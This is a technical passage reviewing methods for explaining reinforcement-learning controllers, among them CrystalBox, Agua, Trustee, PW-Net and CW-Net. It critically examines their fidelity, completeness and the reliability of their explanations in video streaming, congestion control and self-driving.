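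A streaming trace records the throughput a player achieved, which depends on both the connection and the bitrate the player chose. A sender starts slowly and speeds up as it tests how much the connection can carry, so a small chunk may finish downloading before the sender reaches full speed. Suppose a recorded player downloaded a 4-megabit chunk in two seconds, at 2 megabits per second, but the same connection would have delivered a 16-megabit chunk at 4 megabits per second. A simulator that replays the recorded throughput predicts that the larger chunk will take eight seconds instead of four. With five seconds of video in the buffer, it predicts a three-second stall that would not have happened.

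Alomar and colleagues measured the problem with more than ten months of data from Puffer, the platform that also supplied CrystalBox's streaming traces. Puffer assigns viewers to controllers at random, so they could use traces from some controllers to predict how another would perform, then compare the prediction with what that controller's viewers actually experienced. A standard replay simulator mispredicted the stall rate by 49–68%. A neural network trained to imitate the system did no better overall, with errors of 29–187%. Their own method, which estimates the underlying condition of the connection and then calculates the throughput for each bitrate, had errors of at most 28%.

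The bias can reverse a comparison. Alomar and colleagues used their method to adjust an existing controller, then deployed it on Puffer. The adjusted controller stalled 0.7 times as often as a standard alternative, whereas the replay simulator had predicted that it would stall 1.34 times as often.

CrystalBox's forecasts for streaming may therefore be accurate about the simulator but wrong about real connections. The accuracy tests could not have revealed this, because they replayed the held-out traces in the same way. The problem is most worrying for counterfactual actions, since an operator comparing two bitrates wants to know how the result depends on the choice, and the simulator leaves out part of that dependence. The congestion-control results do not have this problem because their traces are synthetic, generated from chosen values for throughput, delay, queue size and loss. How well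 those values represent real networks is a separate question.

An operator with data from a randomised trial could correct the traces before training the predictor. Without such data, it would be safer to present the forecasts as results from a simulator.

### Consequences are not the same as reasons

A forecast of what an action will lead to does not show that the controller chose the action because of that expected outcome. A policy network like Pensieve's turns measurements into bitrate probabilities and need not estimate future stalling to do so. Patel and colleagues' position paper describes a controller that accepts long stalls "despite anticipating" them. However, the forecast comes from the explainer and does not by itself establish whether anything inside the controller represents future stalls.

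Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) argue in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that nobody can in general recover the outcomes behind a trained controller's choices after training. Their proof uses an example in which two first actions lead to different paths, each ending in a reward of 2. The value of the starting state is 2 either way, so it does not reveal which path produced it. This argument rules out reading the expected future from the value function alone, but one can still run the frozen controller to see which path it takes, as CrystalBox does.

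During training, Yau and colleagues kept an extra record of the expected visits to future states that contributed to each action's estimated value. In simple cases where the values fit in a table, multiplying these visits by their rewards and adding up the results gives exactly the value that the controller learned. They compared this record with simulations of what the controller would go on to do.

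Yau and colleagues' record showed that an agent trained on a small, fixed set of past blackjack games overestimated its chance of exceeding 21 after taking another card, so it stopped drawing cards too early. A simulation would show the true odds but not the agent's mistaken estimate, so the agent's caution would look strange. CrystalBox has the same limitation because it learns from what happens after an action, not from what the controller learned to expect. Yau and colleagues' record leaves the controller's training unchanged, but an engineer has to start it before training begins, so it can't be used for a controller that is already trained.

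Forecasts can still expose a fault. For the controller described earlier, which drops to the lowest bitrate whenever the buffer is completely full, CrystalBox should forecast lower quality and no reduction in stalling, so the chosen action would have a lower total than the alternative. The operator would then know that either the controller or the forecast is wrong, and could run further simulations to find out which. Another method would be needed to identify the cause, a misplaced response to a full buffer. Patel and colleagues suggest applying input-based tools to the predictor, but that would show which inputs drive the forecast, and the controller may respond to different ones.

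### Where the method applies, and what has followed

CrystalBox suits systems that give a reward at every step and whose reward is a sum of meaningful parts. In chess or a maze, where the reward comes only at the end, the total reward over five steps would nearly always be zero, and a total over more steps would vary greatly from run to run. A reward such as throughput divided by delay has no separate parts to add up. The method also needs a simulator that can run the controller from many starting points, including those reached by actions the controller would not have chosen.

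Later work still explains actions by their expected results, but changes how people obtain or explore those results. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) presents EARL, a software library that compares the possible outcomes of alternative actions, and demonstrates it on a simulated bike-sharing system. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses language models to answer questions about a controller. One of them identifies the meaningful parts of the reward code and rewrites the code to return each part separately. This could save an engineer work when the reward is separable but its code doesn't return the parts separately. A simple safeguard would be to check that the new parts add up to the original reward.

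Ruggeri and colleagues keep the information about time that would otherwise be lost by forecasting the outcome at each future step separately, so a stall at the next step looks different from a larger one three steps later. Their method can also forecast the probability of an event, which would distinguish a certain small penalty from an unlikely large one.

The method was tested on a simulated taxi that has to collect and deliver a passenger before running out of fuel, with a 10% chance of getting stuck in traffic on each move. With ten units of fuel, the forecast showed a pickup after four or five steps and a drop-off after nine or ten. With nine units, it showed the taxi refuelling first and collecting the passenger at about step 18 or later. Comparing the two forecasts reveals the fuel level at which the controller changes its plan, which a single total would not show.

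Because the taxi world is small, Ruggeri and colleagues could compute the true probabilities and measure the forecasting error directly, without the noise that affects CrystalBox's scores. The average squared errors were at most about 0.0006, but some individual errors were much larger. The worst forecast of running out of fuel was off by about 0.17 for actions the controller chose and 0.34 for actions it did not choose. Most errors were underestimates, because the forecasts start at zero and rise during training, so an event such as running out of fuel would tend to look less likely than it is. The taxi's states are simple enough to list in a table, so the experiment used no embedding and does not show whether a frozen encoder would make such forecasts easier to learn.

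## How can frozen features be translated into concepts that people use?

CrystalBox forecasts an action's consequences but does not describe the situation in which the controller chose it. An operator would describe that situation with phrases such as "volatile network" or "rapidly depleting buffer". Each phrase names a concept, which usually depends on several measurements taken at different times. Agua, which Patel and colleagues built for network systems, translates a frozen controller's embedding into a set of concepts and approximates the controller's output as a weighted sum of them. The idea of a layer of named concepts comes from concept-bottleneck models, but with Agua the original network still chooses the actions.

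### Decision trees as the alternative

Patel and colleagues begin with Gelato, a reinforcement-learning controller that streams live television on the Puffer platform. In one state, Gelato picks a low bitrate even though the buffer is recovering, and an operator wants to know why. The usual approach in networking is to copy the controller into a decision tree and read the branch that the state follows.

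Meng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems*, built an early tool of this kind, called Metis. It collects states in much the same way as DAgger, then resamples them in proportion to

V(s) − minₐ Q(s,a)

This is the difference between the expected return in a state and the return after the worst possible action there. The tree therefore trains on more of the states in which a mistake would greatly reduce the return, such as those with a nearly empty buffer. The trees performed within 2% of the original networks.

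*AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) presents Trustee, a later tool that aims for fidelity instead of return. Trustee fits a tree to a random sample of the data, finds the cases where the tree and the model disagree, adds the model's answers for those cases, and repeats. It keeps the tree with the highest fidelity and prunes it to the branches that cover the most samples. It runs this procedure several times and returns the tree that agrees most often with the others. In Bewley's terms, Trustee is closer to explaining the original model, while Metis is closer to building a replacement. Trustee's pruning may remove branches that matter in rare emergencies, because few samples reach them.

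For Gelato, Trustee's full tree had 195 decision nodes and its pruned tree had 61. The path for the puzzling state consisted of seven comparisons involving the buffer, past chunk sizes and the quality of upcoming chunks. Agua's explanation was mainly "extreme network degradation", with a small contribution from "recent network improvement". The measurements are consistent with both concepts, since download times had risen from one second per chunk to three and then fallen to two. For the medium bitrate the operator had expected, the leading concepts were "moderate network throughput", "avoiding large quality fluctuations" and the absence of "high network throughput".

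### How Agua works

Agua needs a list of concepts. To build it, Patel and colleagues give a language model a survey paper on the controller's field and ask it to summarise what influences decisions. They then ask it for the key concepts behind each of the controller's possible outputs. A text-embedding model, which represents texts with similar meanings as similar vectors, helps find near-duplicates, and an operator edits the list.

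The final lists had 16 concepts for Gelato, eight for the congestion controller Aurora, and ten for LUCID, a classifier that detects floods of traffic meant to knock a server offline. The LUCID list needed little editing, but the researchers had to add concepts for streaming and remove and adjust some for congestion control.

Next, the language model describes the controller's inputs in words. It receives the measurements and the concepts, and fills in a template about how the network, the buffer, the viewing quality and the upcoming chunks behave at the beginning, middle and end of the recorded history.

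Agua then compares each description with each concept. If e(s) is the text vector for the description of state s and e(c) is the vector for concept c, their similarity is

sim(s,c) = e(s)·e(c) / (‖e(s)‖ ‖e(c)‖)

The training label is low for a similarity below 0.2, medium for one between 0.2 and 0.6, and high for one above 0.6. The text vectors come from the text-embedding model and are unrelated to the controller's embedding φ(s).

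The controller enters at the fourth step. A small network with two layers, δ, learns to predict the levels from φ(s). For each concept i and level j it outputs a probability pᵢⱼ, and training minimises

−(1/C) Σᵢ log pᵢ,ₗ₍ᵢ₎

where C is the number of concepts and l(i) is the level that the text comparison gave concept i. In effect, δ is a set of probes that share a layer. The training program blocks its gradients at the embedding, so the controller's weights stay the same.

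Finally, a linear map turns the probabilities into a score for each action a:

yₐ = bₐ + Σᵢ Σⱼ wₐᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ

Agua learns from the controller's recorded outputs. A penalty on the size of the weights pushes many of them towards zero, which makes the explanation shorter but can reduce fidelity. For a numerical output such as Aurora's rate adjustment, Agua divides the range into bins and scores each bin.

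After training, Agua no longer needs the language model. To explain a decision, it passes the state through the frozen encoder and δ, then multiplies each probability by its weight.

### An invented example with two concepts

Suppose a controller chooses between a low and a high bitrate, and the only concepts are "network degradation" and "nearly full buffer". The description of one state has a similarity of 0.70 to the first concept and 0.35 to the second, so the labels are high and medium. After training, δ gives each of these levels a probability of 0.7. With no offsets, the contributions are:

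| Concept and level | Probability | Weight for low bitrate | Contribution | Weight for high bitrate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degradation: low | 0.1 | −1 | −0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Degradation: medium | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Degradation: high | 0.7 | 3 | 2.1 | −4 | −2.8 |
| Full buffer: low | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | −1 | −0.2 |
| Full buffer: medium | 0.7 | −1 | −0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Full buffer: high | 0.1 | −2 | −0.2 | 2 | 0.2 |
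| **Total** | | | **1.3** | | **−2.0** |

The low bitrate has the higher score, which corresponds to a probability of about 96%. Degradation adds 2.0 to its score and the buffer subtracts 0.7, so the explanation is that the poor network outweighed a fairly full buffer.

Patel and colleagues write the total as an L1 norm, which adds absolute values and so is correct only if no contribution is negative. In this example, the norm would give 3.3 for the low bitrate and 4.0 for the high one, reversing the choice.

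Their display method also hides the signs of the contributions. It applies a softmax, which turns every number into a positive share, and scales the shares to add up to the probability of the chosen action. For the low bitrate, "degradation: high" gets 62%. "Degradation: medium", which contributes nothing, gets 8%, while "full buffer: medium", the strongest evidence against the choice, gets only 4%. The signed contributions are more useful to an operator who wants to know what nearly changed the decision.

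### How closely does Agua match its targets?

Patel and colleagues measured fidelity as the share of unseen test cases on which the outputs matched. Agua's scores here are for the version that used the language model GPT-4o. A version that used the open model Llama 3.3 scored within 0.004 of these scores in every case.

| Target | Samples | Trustee, full tree | Trustee, pruned | Agua |
|---|---|---|---|---|
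| Gelato (streaming) | 4,000 for training and testing | 0.946 | 0.949 | 0.983 |
| Aurora (congestion control) | 2,000 training, 4,000 testing | 0.215 | 0.235 | 0.936 |
| LUCID (attack detection) | 1,000 training, 450 testing | 0.991 | 0.977 | 1.000 |

*Toward Trustworthy Learning-Enabled Systems with Concept-Based Explanations* (Patel, Han and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar result in an earlier test on Gelato alone, with 98% for concepts and 94% for Trustee.

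Agua's perfect score for LUCID means that it made no errors in 450 cases, but its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.7%. Trustee's pruned tree made only about ten errors.

The large gap for Aurora is harder to interpret because fidelity counts only exact matches, so a tree that chooses the bin next to the right one gets no credit. For numerical outputs, Jacobs and colleagues use R², which penalises a near miss less than a large error. The tree might score much better on R².

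Agua also has an advantage over Trustee because it works from the embedding, in which Aurora's encoder has already combined the measurements. Trustee has to find useful combinations in the raw inputs, one threshold at a time. The comparison therefore mixes the benefit of using concepts with the benefit of reusing the encoder. Training a tree on the same embedding would help to separate the two.

High fidelity can also be easy to achieve when one action dominates. Meng and colleagues observe that sensible policies often choose the same action in a large share of the states they encounter. Suppose a streaming controller chose one bitrate 80% of the time. An explainer that always predicted that bitrate would score 0.80, so a score of 0.983 would close about 92% of the gap between 0.80 and 1, and a score of 0.949 about 75%. Gelato may choose its most common bitrate much more or less often than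 80% of the time.

Patel and colleagues compared Agua, using different numbers of concepts, with a baseline that always predicts the most common output. With few concepts, Agua did about as well as the baseline. Fidelity rose as they added concepts and then levelled off. The larger concept sets therefore carry information about the controller's choices, although a longer list is harder to read.

### Are the labels stable?

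Language models can describe the same input differently each time. Patel and colleagues asked for repeated descriptions of the same inputs and found the five most prominent concepts overall. On average, more than 80% of these also appeared in the top five for a single description. Results were similar when they added noise of up to 7% of each input's standard deviation. With the same noise added to its inputs, the trained explainer kept almost 90% of its top five concepts.

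A recall of 80% is strong evidence of stability for streaming, which has 16 concepts, but weaker evidence for congestion control, which has eight. Five concepts chosen at random would include, on average, 31% of the top five from a list of 16 and 63% from a list of eight.

The researchers also wrote their own descriptions of 16 streaming states. The labels from their descriptions were close to those from the language model's, and the top five concepts overlapped by more than 72%. But the sample is small, and the researchers and the language model filled in the same template, so any bias in it would affect both sets of descriptions.

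Their published sample description contains a small error. The sizes of five upcoming chunks were 0.272, 0.587, 0.544, 0.891 and 0.874 megabits, but the language model described the middle of the sequence as levelling off at 0.874. Occasional errors like this may average out over thousands of examples, but Patel and colleagues acknowledge that consistent errors would not. δ would learn to reproduce them.

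### Two explanations that led to changes

Aurora's throughput swung up and down even when network conditions seemed stable. Patel and colleagues averaged Agua's explanations over short intervals because Aurora can act several times within a few milliseconds. The leading concept was "rapidly increasing latency" when Aurora cut its sending rate sharply and "decreasing packet loss" when it recovered. They concluded that Aurora had too little information about latency and overreacted to it.

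They added average latency to the inputs, lengthened the history from 10 steps to 15, lowered the learning rate and encouraged more exploration in training. The retrained controller kept its throughput steady and close to the link's capacity. This does not establish that the diagnosis was right, because they changed four things at once, and more exploration or a lower learning rate alone might have helped.

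Another explanation also fits the evidence. If Aurora sends too fast, packets queue up and latency really does rise. Aurora then slows down, the queue empties, and the cycle starts again. In that case, Aurora's problem would be how it responds to latency that it causes itself. Agua explains individual outputs and, according to its developers, does not capture how the controller affects the system.

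In the other case, Gelato had trained on recordings from April and May 2021, but network conditions on Puffer had changed considerably by June 2024. A plot of throughput showed that they had changed, but not how. Patel and colleagues ran Gelato on recordings from both periods and tagged each recording with its three leading concepts. "Volatile network throughput" and "rapidly depleting buffer" had become more common, and "stable buffer" and "extreme network degradation" less common.

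They then retrained Gelato only on recordings with concepts that were under-represented in the old data. This controller reached a higher average viewing quality, on slow connections and overall, than one retrained on all the new data, which did not catch up even after more than 10 million steps. The concepts helped to choose the data, but the experiment does not show whether a simpler rule, such as picking the recordings with the most variable throughput, would have worked as well. Patel and colleagues cite earlier findings that training is difficult when recordings vary widely, so any sensible way of narrowing the data might help.

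Such gains can be uneven. In the 2024 experiment, Patel and colleagues retrained Gelato on recordings in which "extreme network degradation" was prominent. Viewing quality improved considerably on slow connections and stayed about the same overall, but it fell slightly in states where the buffer was draining rapidly.

In all these cases the explanation left the controller unchanged, and later retraining produced a new one. The new controller has a different embedding, so an engineer has to train δ and the linear map again before using Agua on it. The operator also needs to test the new controller's performance from scratch.

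### Where the concept names come from

The labels come from a language model's description of the controller's input, not from anything the controller does. If δ predicts "rapidly depleting buffer" well, the embedding contains information about what the language model would write. A large weight on that concept means that this information helps predict the action. As with any probe or surrogate, neither result shows that the controller uses the information. Language models newer than GPT-4o (2024) would probably describe the input more accurately, but even a perfect description of the input would not show how the controller uses it.

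The fidelity score doesn't show whether the concept names are right either. If someone swapped the names "nearly full buffer" and "startup of video" after training, every prediction, and therefore the fidelity score, would stay the same, but the explanations would be wrong. Only the text comparison ties each name to its meaning, so how accurately δ predicts the concept levels matters as much as Agua's fidelity.

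Agua's method of collecting concepts may also make its explanations sound more sensible than the controller is, because they may describe a poor decision using reasons for a good one. The language model lists reasons for each possible output, drawing on a survey of how such systems work. The published prompt describes a rapidly depleting buffer as leading to a switch to the lowest quality. Other concepts, such as "avoiding large quality fluctuations", are aims of a good controller rather than network conditions.

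The linear map limits this problem because it learns from the controller's real choices. For the flawed controller that drops to the lowest bitrate whenever the buffer is completely full, Agua could reveal the flaw by giving "nearly full buffer" a positive weight for that bitrate. But if the levels do not separate a completely full buffer from a nearly full one, Agua will either miss the flaw or attribute the choice to something else.

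### Different explanations with the same outputs

Several explanations can produce identical predictions. Suppose two concepts always have the same level, as might nearly happen with "volatile network throughput" and "network volatility needing switches", both on the streaming list. If their combined weight is 2, the linear map could use weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 5 and −3. The penalty on large weights rules out 5 and −3 and slightly favours an equal split, but that preference provides no information about the controller.

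The problem arises even when concepts are unrelated. Patel and colleagues describe δ's outputs as probabilities, so the values for each concept's three levels add up to 1. Adding 1 to all three weights of one concept therefore adds 1 to its contribution in every state, and subtracting 1 from all three weights of another concept cancels the effect.

In the invented example, degradation contributed 2.0 to the low bitrate and the buffer contributed −0.7. Moving one unit from degradation to the buffer changes these to 1.0 and 0.3. The total is still 1.3, but the buffer now appears to count for the low bitrate instead of against it. The penalty again distinguishes between such versions, but only weakly, because its coefficient is 0.00001.

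An engineer can remove this ambiguity by reporting how much each contribution differs from its average over many states, which cancels out any constant shift. This does not help with overlapping concepts or with the deeper problem that entirely different concept lists might achieve similar fidelity. Patel and colleagues concede that when several routes can lead to the same prediction, a post-hoc explanation may not reflect the model's actual reasoning. Researchers have to intervene on the controller's internal features to find out which route it takes.

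### Does the list of concepts leave anything out?

A set of concepts is complete if it contains enough information to recover the original model's outputs. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced a score for this:

completeness = (A_c − A_r) / (A_m − A_r)

Here A_c is the best accuracy that a predictor can reach from the concepts through the model's own head, A_m is the accuracy of the full model and A_r is the accuracy of random guessing. A controller's own actions can serve as the right answers, which makes A_m equal to 1. With six bitrates, random guessing would be right one time in six, so a fidelity of 0.983 would give a completeness of about 0.98. If the controller chose one bitrate 80% of the time, always guessing that bitrate would be a stricter baseline and would lower completeness to about 0.92.

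Yeh and colleagues give an example in which leaving out one concept removes all the information about a model's answer. The model answers yes when an odd number of ten independent concepts are present, and each concept is as likely to be present as absent. Someone who knows nine of them can still only guess the answer, so those nine have a completeness of 0, while all ten have a completeness of 1. Testing the concepts one at a time would wrongly suggest that none of them matters.

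Agua's linear map could not represent this rule even with all ten concepts, because the effect of each property depends on the others. Low fidelity can therefore mean that a concept is missing or that the linear map is too simple.

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, separate these two sources of error. They consider methods that turn an embedding into concept values, use a decoder to rebuild the embedding from those values, and pass the result through the original head. They prove that

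completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

The reconstruction error is the typical distance between the original embedding and the rebuilt one. The fidelity error is the resulting difference in output, and the completeness error is the smallest difference that any head reading the concepts could achieve. The original head magnifies a change in the embedding by at most a factor of L. If L is 2 and the reconstruction error is 0.1, the root-mean-square difference in output is at most 0.2.

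In tests on an image classifier, the actual fidelity error was about a quarter of this limit just before the last layer and about a tenth of it at an earlier layer. Most reconstruction errors were in directions that barely affected the output.

Only part of this guarantee carries over to Agua. Agua maps concepts directly to outputs and never rebuilds the embedding, so it has no corresponding guarantee from reconstruction. The comparison between completeness and fidelity still holds, because the best possible head must do at least as well as Agua's linear map. If Agua matches 98.3% of Gelato's choices on some set of states, its concept probabilities contain enough information to match at least that share.

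Kůr and colleagues also prove that signed contributions plus a baseline add up exactly to the output when the path from concepts to output is linear apart from a constant. This applies to Agua's scores but not to the probabilities that a softmax computes from them. The total is the explainer's score, so this result doesn't remove the gap between that score and the controller's.

None of these guarantees makes the concepts readable. Having one "concept" for every number in the embedding would be perfectly complete but explain nothing. Kůr and colleagues state that the meaning of concepts needs separate evaluation. Like the vectors in concept embedding models, Agua's probabilities can also carry information that the concepts' names do not convey.

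Niedermayer, Monschein and Waldhorst, in *Measuring Concept Completeness for Explainability in AI-Driven Network Functions*, tested Agua's concept lists in a different way. They represented each concept as a direction in a model's internal space and measured how much of the variation between states lay along those directions. The concepts covered 13% of the variation for streaming, 9% for congestion control and 13% for attack detection. By comparison, 16 random directions in the same 3,096-dimensional space would cover about 0.5% on average.

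Because a few concepts cannot cover thousands of dimensions, Niedermayer and colleagues also kept only the directions with the most variation and measured how many of these the concepts could cover almost completely. By this measure, the congestion-control concepts covered the directions that hold about 76% of the variation, which the researchers call "substantial" completeness. The other two lists reached roughly 58–64%, which they call "moderate".

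These higher figures are probably not very informative about the concepts, because almost any eight directions will cover all of an eight-dimensional space once projected into it. Eight random directions would therefore have scored about the same as the eight congestion-control concepts. The score mainly measures how much of the variation the eight strongest directions hold, which is 76%. The 9% that the concepts cover in the full space looks modest by comparison.

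It is also unclear whether the test measured the controllers themselves. All three systems had representations of exactly 3,096 dimensions despite their different designs, which suggests that the vectors came from the text-embedding model. Even a correct measurement of the controller's own embedding would be limited because, as Niedermayer and colleagues acknowledge, a feature can vary very little and still decide the action. In streaming, a small change in an activation might signal that the buffer is about to run out.

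## Can the last layer be replaced by a readable one without loss?

Agua runs alongside the controller, so its concepts don't influence the action even when they predict it well. A wrapper's readable head chooses the actions, so the explanation describes a step in every decision, but the result is a new controller that the engineer has to test again.

### Turning similarity into an action

Kenny, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*, introduced the prototype-wrapper network, or PW-Net. A prototype is an example state that stands for an action, such as a picture of a left-hand bend for "steer left". People choose the prototypes before training. Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco (2023), in *Understanding Deep RL agent decisions*, set out how the network gets from a state to an action:

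1. The frozen encoder turns the state into its embedding φ(s).
2. For each action i and prototype j, a small linear layer converts the embedding into a new vector, zᵢⱼ.
3. The network measures the distance d between zᵢⱼ and the prototype's vector, and turns it into a similarity score, log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where ε is a small positive number.
4. It multiplies each score by a weight that people have fixed in advance, and adds up the results for each action.

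Only the linear layers in the second step learn anything. Their training target is the original controller's action.

Suppose a racing car has one prototype for a right-hand bend, with weight +1, and one for a left-hand bend, with weight −1. A positive total steers the car right. With ε = 0.01, a state at a squared distance of 0.5 from the right-hand prototype and 4 from the left-hand one gets similarity scores of about 1.08 and 0.22. The weighted total is 1.08 − 0.22 = 0.86, so the car steers right, and the explanation is that the road resembles the right-hand example much more than the left-hand one.

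A state "resembles" a prototype here if the network places the two close together. Training does this when it helps to reproduce the controller's steering, whether or not they look alike to a person. A wet straight road and a dry bend could be equally close to the right-hand prototype if the controller steers right on both. The similarity scores determine the action, but a person who compares pictures of the state and the prototype may see a resemblance that the network does not use.

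### Returns with hand-picked examples

Borzillo and colleagues compared PW-Net with the original controllers in two games played from raw pixels, running 30 episodes for each of 15 random seeds. In Car Racing, the average return was 218.57 with PW-Net and 218.41 without it. In Pong, it was 10.72 with PW-Net and 11.94 without it, a drop of about 10%, which is several times the variation between seeds. Kenny, Tucker and Shah report that wrapping a controller in PW-Net does not worsen performance, which fits the Car Racing result but not the Pong result.

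The wrapper chose the same action as the original in about 89% of Pong states. Some disagreements were probably harmless, since some of the game's six actions produce the same movement. Agreement was again a poor guide to return. Another wrapper that Borzillo and colleagues built agreed in 88% of states and scored 13.03.

### Why learning the examples can go wrong

Choosing prototypes by hand takes expertise and is hardly possible when a state is a list of joint angles instead of a picture. A controller can instead learn prototypes during training, using extra losses that group states by action and keep the groups apart. Vamshi and Yang tested a variant that learned prototypes and actions together. It averaged 131 on Lunar Lander and −10 on Car Racing, compared with 215 and 220 for the original controller.

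Vamshi and Yang attribute the poor scores to the joint objective, because arranging the prototypes neatly can conflict with reproducing the controller's actions. The encoder is frozen here, unlike in the joint training of Aurora and its predictor, so the damage is limited to the new head.

A learned prototype is a vector that may match no real state, so the method replaces it with the nearest recorded one to give people something they can look at. If this happens only after training, the rest of the head has adapted to a vector that is no longer there. Borzillo and colleagues tested this with their own simple variants of PW-Net. In Car Racing, replacing the prototypes only at the end gave a return of 112.05, and replacing them every two rounds during the later part of training gave 111.97. The more frequent replacement cut the average squared error in the actions from 344 to 2.9 but did not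 improve the return.

Their main design, however, also learned its prototypes jointly and lost no performance, scoring 219.35 in Car Racing and 13.03 in Pong. Its actions draw on a common pool of prototypes, a penalty discourages one action from using the same prototype twice, and the prototypes start at the centres of clusters of recorded states. Borzillo and colleagues credit both the pool and the starting points for the result. With six prototypes, though, random starting points did almost as well, at 219.05. The starting points mattered more with only four prototypes, when random ones returned 211.48 and cluster centres returned 219.20.

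*This State Looks Like That* trains a controller around prototypes from the beginning. Each prototype has its own distribution of actions, and the controller mixes these according to similarity. On continuous control tasks, it performed as well as a controller trained with the standard version of the same algorithm. Joint learning can therefore work, so Vamshi and Yang's explanation is best read as a reason it is fragile.

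### Choosing the examples in a separate stage

Vamshi and Yang avoid the conflict by selecting the prototypes before training the wrapper. They run the frozen controller, record its embeddings and actions, and sort the states into classes by action. If the actions are continuous, a state's class is the control that the controller uses most strongly there. They then train a small network with two losses to compress each embedding to 50 numbers.

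One loss gives each class a movable reference point, pulls the states of that class towards it and pushes other states away. The other preserves the local shape of the data. It treats the neighbourhood of a state as a flat three-dimensional patch, and counts another state as similar according to its distance o from the patch and its distance p along it:

similarity = 1 / (1 + o²)⁴ × 1 / (1 + p)^0.5

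Vamshi and Yang held these exponents fixed while varying other settings. The similarity is about 0.71 for a state one unit along the patch and about 0.06 for a state one unit off it. The method averages this measure over both directions so that it accounts for each state's patch.

After training, the recorded state nearest to each reference point becomes the prototype for that class. Selecting the prototypes takes about seven hours on one graphics processor, or two hours if the similarity calculations run in parallel. The second stage freezes these prototypes and trains PW-Net to imitate the controller.

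The table gives the average returns. People chose the fixed prototypes for Car Racing and Pong. For the other tasks, these came from simple rules, such as averaging the states in a class. In Acrobot, where the controller swings up a two-part pendulum, returns closer to zero are better.

| Environment | Original controller | PW-Net, fixed prototypes | PW-Net, automatic prototypes | Jointly learned prototypes |
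|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Racing | 219.56 | 220.72 | 220.91 | −10.23 |
| Pong | 12.07 | 10.72 | 14.96 | 8.64 |
| BipedalWalker | 312.32 | 308.27 | 312.10 | 197.85 |
| Lunar Lander | 214.75 | 216.38 | 218.01 | 131.01 |
| Humanoid Standup | 74,931 | 74,980 | 75,113 | – |
| Acrobot | −85.54 | −84.67 | −83.12 | – |

Every wrapper with prototypes fixed before training performed within 3% of the original, except in Pong. The readable copies did much worse on simulated robots, where trees lost around half the return. The wrappers probably did better because they keep the frozen encoder, which does most of the processing, and replace only one linear layer, whereas a tree has to replace the whole network.

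In the same figures, the wrapper earned similar returns whether its prototypes were hand-picked states, class averages or automatically selected states, which suggests that the trainable layers can adapt to almost any sensible set. If so, a high return is weak evidence that the prototypes are good explanations. Prototypes placed at cluster centres were an exception, scoring −423 on Lunar Lander and −19 on Pong. Vamshi and Yang state that the methods differed only in how they selected prototypes, but class averages are similar to cluster centres and worked well in Acrobot, so the cluster-centre baseline may have had some other fault.

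In Pong, the automatic prototypes scored 14.96 and the original controller scored 12.07. Vamshi and Yang suggest that comparing states with typical examples can help a controller generalise. The higher score is an advantage if the wrapper replaces the original, but by Bewley's standard it counts against the wrapper as an explanation of the original.

Sorting actions into classes can also make the explanations less precise. The method ignores the sign of a continuous action unless it lists the two directions separately, as it does for steering in Car Racing. For a walking robot, a strong push forwards and a strong pull backwards at the same joint fall into one class, so a single example has to represent both.

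### A concept layer inside a self-driving car

A prototype shows a whole scene, so the viewer has to work out which part matters. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) instead uses named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". Its concept-wrapper network, CW-Net, wraps an experimental planner from the robotaxi company Motional.

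The planner chooses among candidate trajectories, which are possible paths for the car over the next few seconds. A scene encoder summarises the road and traffic as internal features. A final reward layer uses these features to score each candidate, and the planner picks the one with the highest score.

CW-Net keeps the encoder frozen and replaces the reward layer with two new parts. A classifier turns the features into concept values, and the second part scores the trajectories from those values. CW-Net is trained on labels that record which concepts are present in a scene, which ties each unit to its name. It also learns to reproduce the original planner's decisions, which keeps the driving close to the original.

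In simulation, Kenny and colleagues reported that CW-Net's driving differed from the original planner's by less than 1%, except on two measures of error when starting from a stop, where CW-Net did better by 1.1% and 1.3%. However, as in Paleja and colleagues' motorway test, a small average difference can hide dangerous choices, so a wrapper for a car also needs testing on rare situations.

The concepts did much worse than the driving:

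| Measure | What it counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct answers, present or absent | 54% |
| Precision | Reported concepts that were really there | 23% |
| Recall | Concepts really there that CW-Net reported | 77% |
| F1 | Balance of precision and recall | 0.31 |

If these rates described a single concept, it would be present in about 164 of every 1,000 scenes. CW-Net would detect it in 126 of those scenes, miss it in 38, and falsely detect it in 422 others. A classifier that always answered "absent" would be right 84% of the time but useless as an explanation. A single concept with a precision of 23% and a recall of 77% would have an F1 of 0.35. The reported F1 is 0.31, which suggests that the scores are averages over concepts and that some concepts score even lower.

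These scores come from the preprint, which Kenny and colleagues revised in 2025, before *Nature* published the work in September 2026. *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (MIT News, 2026) attributes CW-Net's accuracy in identifying concepts to a training set of 130 million labelled scenes, but the preprint's scores do not support that accuracy claim.

An explanation that is wrong about the road may still describe the planner correctly. If the encoder's features on an empty road resemble those for a stopped vehicle, a report of "approaching stopped vehicle" may accurately describe the planner. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes one such case from the road tests. The accuracy score counts such reports as errors, so some of the 422 false reports in the example could be useful, but the score doesn't show how many.

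### What "causally faithful" guarantees

Kenny told MIT News that CW-Net is "causally faithful in how it makes decisions". Tomov, a co-author who works at Motional, makes a stronger claim, that if the car brakes, a concept triggered the braking and the car can report which one.

The claim is well founded because the new reward layer scores trajectories from the concept values, so changing those values can change which trajectory the controller chooses. Deleting a surrogate, by contrast, would not affect the controller.

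The guarantee covers only the planner, however, and a car has other systems that can brake. Tomov's post describes a test in which a backup safety system stopped the car for a cyclist when the planner would have kept going. No concept triggered the braking, but the concepts were still informative because they did not show the planner responding to the cyclist.

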